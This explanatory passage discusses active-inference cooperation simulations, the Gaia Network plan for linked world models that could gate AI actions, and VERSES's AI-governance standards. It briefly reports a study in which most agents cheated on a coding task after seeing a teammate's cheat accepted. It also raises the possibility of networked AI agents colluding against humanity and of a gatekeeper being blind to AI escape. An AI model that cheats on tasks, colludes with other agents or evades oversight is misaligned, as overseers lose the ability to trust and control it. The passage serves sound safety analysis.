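Albarracin and colleagues now conclude that foresight makes an agent more sensitive to the consequences it predicts, whether or not these favour cooperation. This claim is more plausible than the original one. It also allows that a patient agent with no concern for anyone might cooperate if it expected to meet the same partner again or had a reputation to protect. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by adding reputation to the game.

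### What active inference adds

The hand calculations above use points, probabilities and a weight on the partner's points, without free energy. Economists have long used similar models of altruism. Albarracin and colleagues concede that any agent should show the same split between prediction and concern if it predicts its partner separately from deciding how much the partner's outcomes count. They point to related results in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's reward function but has to infer it first.

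They claim a different advantage for active inference, a common unit. The partner's welfare, the agent's own preferences and the value of learning more about the partner all enter the decision as expected free energy, so the agent can trade them off directly. Another kind of Bayesian agent could make the same trade-offs, but they say its designer would have to add curiosity and concern for others separately.

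This is persuasive for curiosity, which is already part of expected free energy, but less so for concern. The standard formula for expected free energy has no term for a partner, and the authors added G_other and λ themselves, much as the designer of a reinforcement learner might. A common unit also doesn't make two people's welfare comparable. If one user's preferences were recorded on a scale twice as wide as another's, the agent would give that user's wishes twice the weight, even though nobody had decided it should.

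The authors have also not yet isolated the effect of the curiosity term, which would require comparing the same agents with and without it. A fuller test would compare them with a conventional Bayesian agent that has the same opponent model and λ, plus a bonus for exploration. If the two behaved alike, the case for active inference would rest on convenience and on how easy its models are to inspect.

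### From one partner to many people

The researchers set a constant λ in these simulations, so the results show what concern for others does once an agent has it, but not how to instil it. Today's language-model agents have no such setting, and other agents can influence their behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found in one experiment that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every test.

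The game also leaves out much of what makes alignment difficult. It has two players and four outcomes, and both players see exactly what happened after every round. Above all, the agent already knows how many points each outcome is worth to its partner, so it never has to find out what is good for the partner. It uses opponent inference only to learn how the partner tends to behave and how much the partner cares about others. An AI system dealing with people would have to learn what is good for them, and one with a high λ and a mistaken idea of someone's welfare could do a lot of harm.

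The authors plan to move on to simulated worlds where agents gather resources and choose their partners, then to tasks that require communication, and eventually to games with people. For larger groups, they propose giving the agent's own outcomes a weight of 1 − λ and dividing λ equally among everyone else. With λ = 0.5 and 100 other people, each person would count for one hundredth as much as the agent. A setting that produces reliable cooperation between two players could therefore let an agent cause a large loss to any one person for a small gain of its own.

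## The Gaia Network and VERSES's proposals for governance

Albarracin's simulations involve small groups of agents with simple tasks. Two related proposals would connect far larger numbers of people and machines through shared infrastructure. The Gaia Network is a plan for a worldwide network of scientific models that could also be used to judge whether an AI system's actions are safe. VERSES promoted a set of technical standards as a way to govern AI. Albarracin has no documented part in the Gaia Network and only an indirect one in VERSES's proposals.

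### Who proposed the Gaia Network

Roman Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann introduced the network in December 2023 in *Gaia Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* followed in January 2024, with Kaufmann as main author. His company, Digital Gaia, had already built a prototype. An earlier white paper on the architecture is credited to Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team.

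Albarracin isn't named in any of these bylines or in the first post's acknowledgements. Leventov and Kaufmann write that they worked with leading experts in collective intelligence and active inference, but they don't name them. The network's design and the arguments for it are Leventov and Kaufmann's, though it resembles the network in the VERSES white paper that Albarracin co-wrote, since agents in both exchange beliefs in a shared format.

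### How the network would work

Gaia would link probabilistic models much as the web links pages, with each model tied to a particular part of the world. A model of a farm, for instance, might use rainfall and soil data to estimate how much a new strain of maize raises the yield. Some of the model's quantities matter only to that farm, but the average gain from the strain matters to everyone who might plant it. The modeller would tag that average with an entry in a common vocabulary, so that software could detect when two studies were estimating the same thing.

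The network would then pool the results and offer them to other models as starting assumptions. For example, if one study estimates a yield gain of 10% and another 16%, and the first gets three times the weight, the pooled estimate is (3 × 10 + 16)/4, or 11.5%. A third study could start from that figure and update it with its own data, so its researchers wouldn't have to search the literature by hand.

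Each agent sets its own weights, without a central authority. It decides how far to trust a study using evidence such as the publisher's credentials or outside checks on the data. An agent that trusted both studies equally would start from 13%. Kaufmann expects agents to converge on the same ways of judging studies as evidence builds up.

Pooling can hide disagreement, because it combines the numbers that describe each distribution, such as its mean and variance, rather than the distributions themselves. If both studies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the network averages their variances, it produces a single bell curve centred on 11.5%. Under that curve, the probability of a gain of 16% or more is only about 1%, compared with about 13% under a weighted mixture of the two original curves. Kaufmann answers that separate peaks usually mean a quantity covers several different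 things, such as two types of soil, and that the modeller should split it. This advice is sensible, but the modeller can follow it only if somebody has noticed the disagreement.

Models would also publish updated beliefs that include what they borrowed from the pool, so they could count the same evidence twice, as the agents in the belief-sharing simulations did. A researcher can switch off the borrowed assumptions to isolate what a study adds, but Kaufmann presents this as optional.

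Contributors would earn credit according to how much their results reduced free energy in the models that used them, and funders could reward them for it. Each model calculates this reduction for itself, so comparing contributions across fields would require a way to convert between the models' measurements. A correct result that contradicts a model's assumptions could also raise the model's free energy at first, and so earn less credit than a result that confirms them.

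Finally, decision software would query the network before anyone acted. Kaufmann imagines a manager considering regenerative farming for a 30,000-hectare farm with deteriorating soil. The software would simulate different combinations of seeds and practices, and estimate the next harvest, the chance of crop failure and the long-term effect on the soil.

### Judging the risk of AI actions

Leventov and Kaufmann present the network as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, proposed by the AI safety researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple. In that plan, AI systems close to human-level generality would help build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would train an AI system inside the simulation and formally verify that the system respected people's broad preferences and avoided catastrophes.

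Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed something similar called an "AI scientist". This would be a probabilistic model of the world that checked every high-stakes action by any AI agent, so that safety wouldn't depend on how the agents were designed. It would have to account for its own uncertainty, or it would approve actions that only seemed safe.

Kaufmann argues that the Gaia Network could do this job without anyone building one enormous model. The decision software would simulate an action under many models, weight the results by each model's plausibility, and estimate the probability of a harmful outcome. For example, if three models put the chance of serious harm at 1%, 2% and 30%, and have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined risk is 4.2%, compared with 1% if the gatekeeper used only the most plausible model. Most of the combined risk comes from the least plausible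 model.

The two designs differ most in how they connect modelling with action. Davidad's plan keeps them largely separate, while each Gaia agent would observe its own part of the world, update its model, and act or recommend actions. Leventov and Kaufmann expect this to expose mistakes quickly, because the agents would constantly test their models against reality. They also don't require formal proofs. They think a rough network that people can start building now would reduce risk more than a rigorous one that might not be finished in time.

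The Gaia Network's approach gives up the guarantee that made Davidad's plan attractive. Constant testing also works much better for predictions about crops, which can be checked every season, than for predictions about catastrophes that have never happened. A gatekeeper that had learned mostly from farms and supply chains might have very little information about how an AI system could escape human control.

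Leventov and Kaufmann also argue that the network would resist false information. It would keep a permanent record of every contribution, so agents could go back through it to find bad models and reduce their weight. They compare this to an immune system that gets stronger with exposure. They acknowledge that their argument is heuristic, with plenty of indirect evidence but no direct evidence yet. Agents would also use models stored on the network to decide whom to trust, and an attacker could try to corrupt those models too.

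### The Fangorn prototype

Digital Gaia built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023 to assess farming and land-restoration projects. Each of its agents handled one plot of land. The agent selected a suitable model, combined the project's own reports with public satellite data, and predicted the land's condition. Where the model allowed, it also recommended actions. It then shared its estimates with the agents for other plots.

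The main partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages community-led projects in Colombia. The team used GPT-4 to turn scientific papers, field reports and expert knowledge into model code. They wanted investors and buyers of carbon credits to be able to verify the assessment themselves instead of relying on a company's closed software.

In the comments on the first post, Kaufmann reported that the pilot went so well that its users kept asking for a finished product, but gave no figures. The team lacked the funding to build the product. Kaufmann also said that the team had not fully implemented or validated the free-energy economy or the trust models, and considered neither crucial for a small, controlled pilot. That may be right, but an open network would need the trust models to keep out false information. Fangorn also assessed the condition of land, which is a very different task from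 assessing the actions of an AI system.

The January 2024 primer described the network as not yet deployed on a large scale. It announced a consortium of organisations and individuals working on regional economies and sustainable supply chains. No large-scale version appears to have followed by late 2026. A July 2025 directory entry at ErUM-Data-Hub for a "Gaia Lab" may be related. The entry describes a decentralised research group that wanted to build a safe communication network for world models. The group's aims and methods are similar to the Gaia Network's, but the entry names no members and mentions no link to Kaufmann or Leventov.

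### Objections and replies

Agustín Covarrubias, commenting on the primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the project would spread beyond a few niche users. He said it would have to change how scientists plan, fund, carry out and publish their work, and persuade businesses and individuals to base decisions on a complicated new system, all before AI became dangerous. He added that most scientists barely know Bayesian methods and would have little reason to join while the network was small.

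Leventov agreed that the plan was very ambitious and unlikely to succeed, but replied that Davidad's plan was even more demanding. Both would need AI tools to do most of the technical work. Leventov expected the first users to be by far the hardest to recruit, but thought that once enough organisations used explicit models, the benefits of sharing them would be so large that something like Gaia would emerge almost by default. Covarrubias thought this argument relied on many hidden premises and that a convincing working prototype could resolve the disagreement, but accepted some of Leventov's other points, including that a project can start outside AI safety and still be useful to it.

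The hardest question was why companies developing advanced AI would submit to such a system. Leventov suggested that they might be convinced that it was safe, or that a broad consensus might coerce them, perhaps through economic pressure. Leventov added that every AI safety plan faces the same problem, which is largely true, but the problem weakens one of the main arguments for Gaia. Kaufmann had argued in the primer that the safety benefits would follow from ordinary economic incentives and not depend on political will. Those incentives might lead a farm to share data about its soil, but they give an AI company little reason to let an outside network veto its products.

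Leventov and Kaufmann raised the possibility that the network's AI agents could collude against humanity. They believed careful design could almost certainly prevent this, and cited six general principles by the researcher Eric Drexler, but they left the mechanisms as an open research task. Elsewhere in the same post, they listed "built-in anti-collusion mechanisms" among the reasons a rogue AI would find it hard to operate on the network. They also acknowledged that competition between agents would create pressure to make them more general and capable, which could be an extra risk compared with Davidad's plan.

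### VERSES on standards and law

VERSES approached a similar problem through regulation. In July 2023 it released a report on AI governance that drew on legal expertise from the law firm Dentons and guidance from the Spatial Web Foundation, a standards organisation. In a summary on its website, VERSES argued that market-led and government-led regulation both focus on the companies that develop and deploy AI, and that neither prepares for AI systems that may one day govern themselves.

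VERSES's solution starts with a common language in which machines can represent places, meanings and social rules. AI systems could use it to explain their actions, and people could use it to correct the systems and gradually allow them more autonomy. In 2020, the Spatial Web Foundation partnered with the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards, to lead work on a standard for this purpose, P2874. One of the standard's aims was "law as code", or converting regulations into a form that machines can read, share and execute. At a 2023 workshop of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, a presentation of the partners' work also included the question of how to enforce AI laws inside AI systems.

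Some rules would suit this approach well. A drone can measure its height and position, so it can check whether it is complying with a rule against flying above 120 metres near an airport. A duty to take reasonable care is much harder to convert, because a programmer would have to decide in advance what counts as reasonable, which is normally a court's decision. A drone that interpreted the height limit correctly could still break it if its preferences gave more weight to a fast delivery.

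VERSES also proposed rating autonomous systems on a scale from basic pattern recognition to causal reasoning and human-like adaptability. The scale mainly measures capability, and a more capable system isn't necessarily safer. To try out its approach, VERSES announced the Prometheus Project with Dentons and the Spatial Web Foundation. The project was to be a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies and officials could test new AI systems in simulation before wide release.

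The website summary mentions Friston's work but not Albarracin. Albarracin's closest documented contribution is a later research paper, *Agentic rulebooks using active inference* (2025), which applies active inference to environmental sustainability. Raw Data Library lists its authors as Axel Constant, Albarracin, Marco Perin, Hari Thiruvengada and Friston. Albarracin also co-wrote the white paper, which called for a shared modelling language and communication protocol, close to what the standard was meant to provide. Neither paper shows that Albarracin helped write the company's policy positions.

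VERSES had a commercial interest in those positions. In the same summary, it said it was already using the standards to build its own agents, which it described as explainable, adaptable and better able to align with human goals. If regulators had adopted the standards, VERSES would have had a head start. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but evidence for the safety claims would need to come from someone with less to gain.

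VERSES can no longer provide that evidence. It announced in January 2026 that it was cutting about half its workforce, according to Stockwatch. In June, after failing to raise money, find a merger partner or sell assets, it gave up AI research, blaming limited capital and the time needed to bring products to market. Friston resigned as chief science officer. Thiruvengada, Albarracin's co-author on the rulebooks paper, resigned as chief technology officer in a dispute with the board over unpaid wages and other matters.
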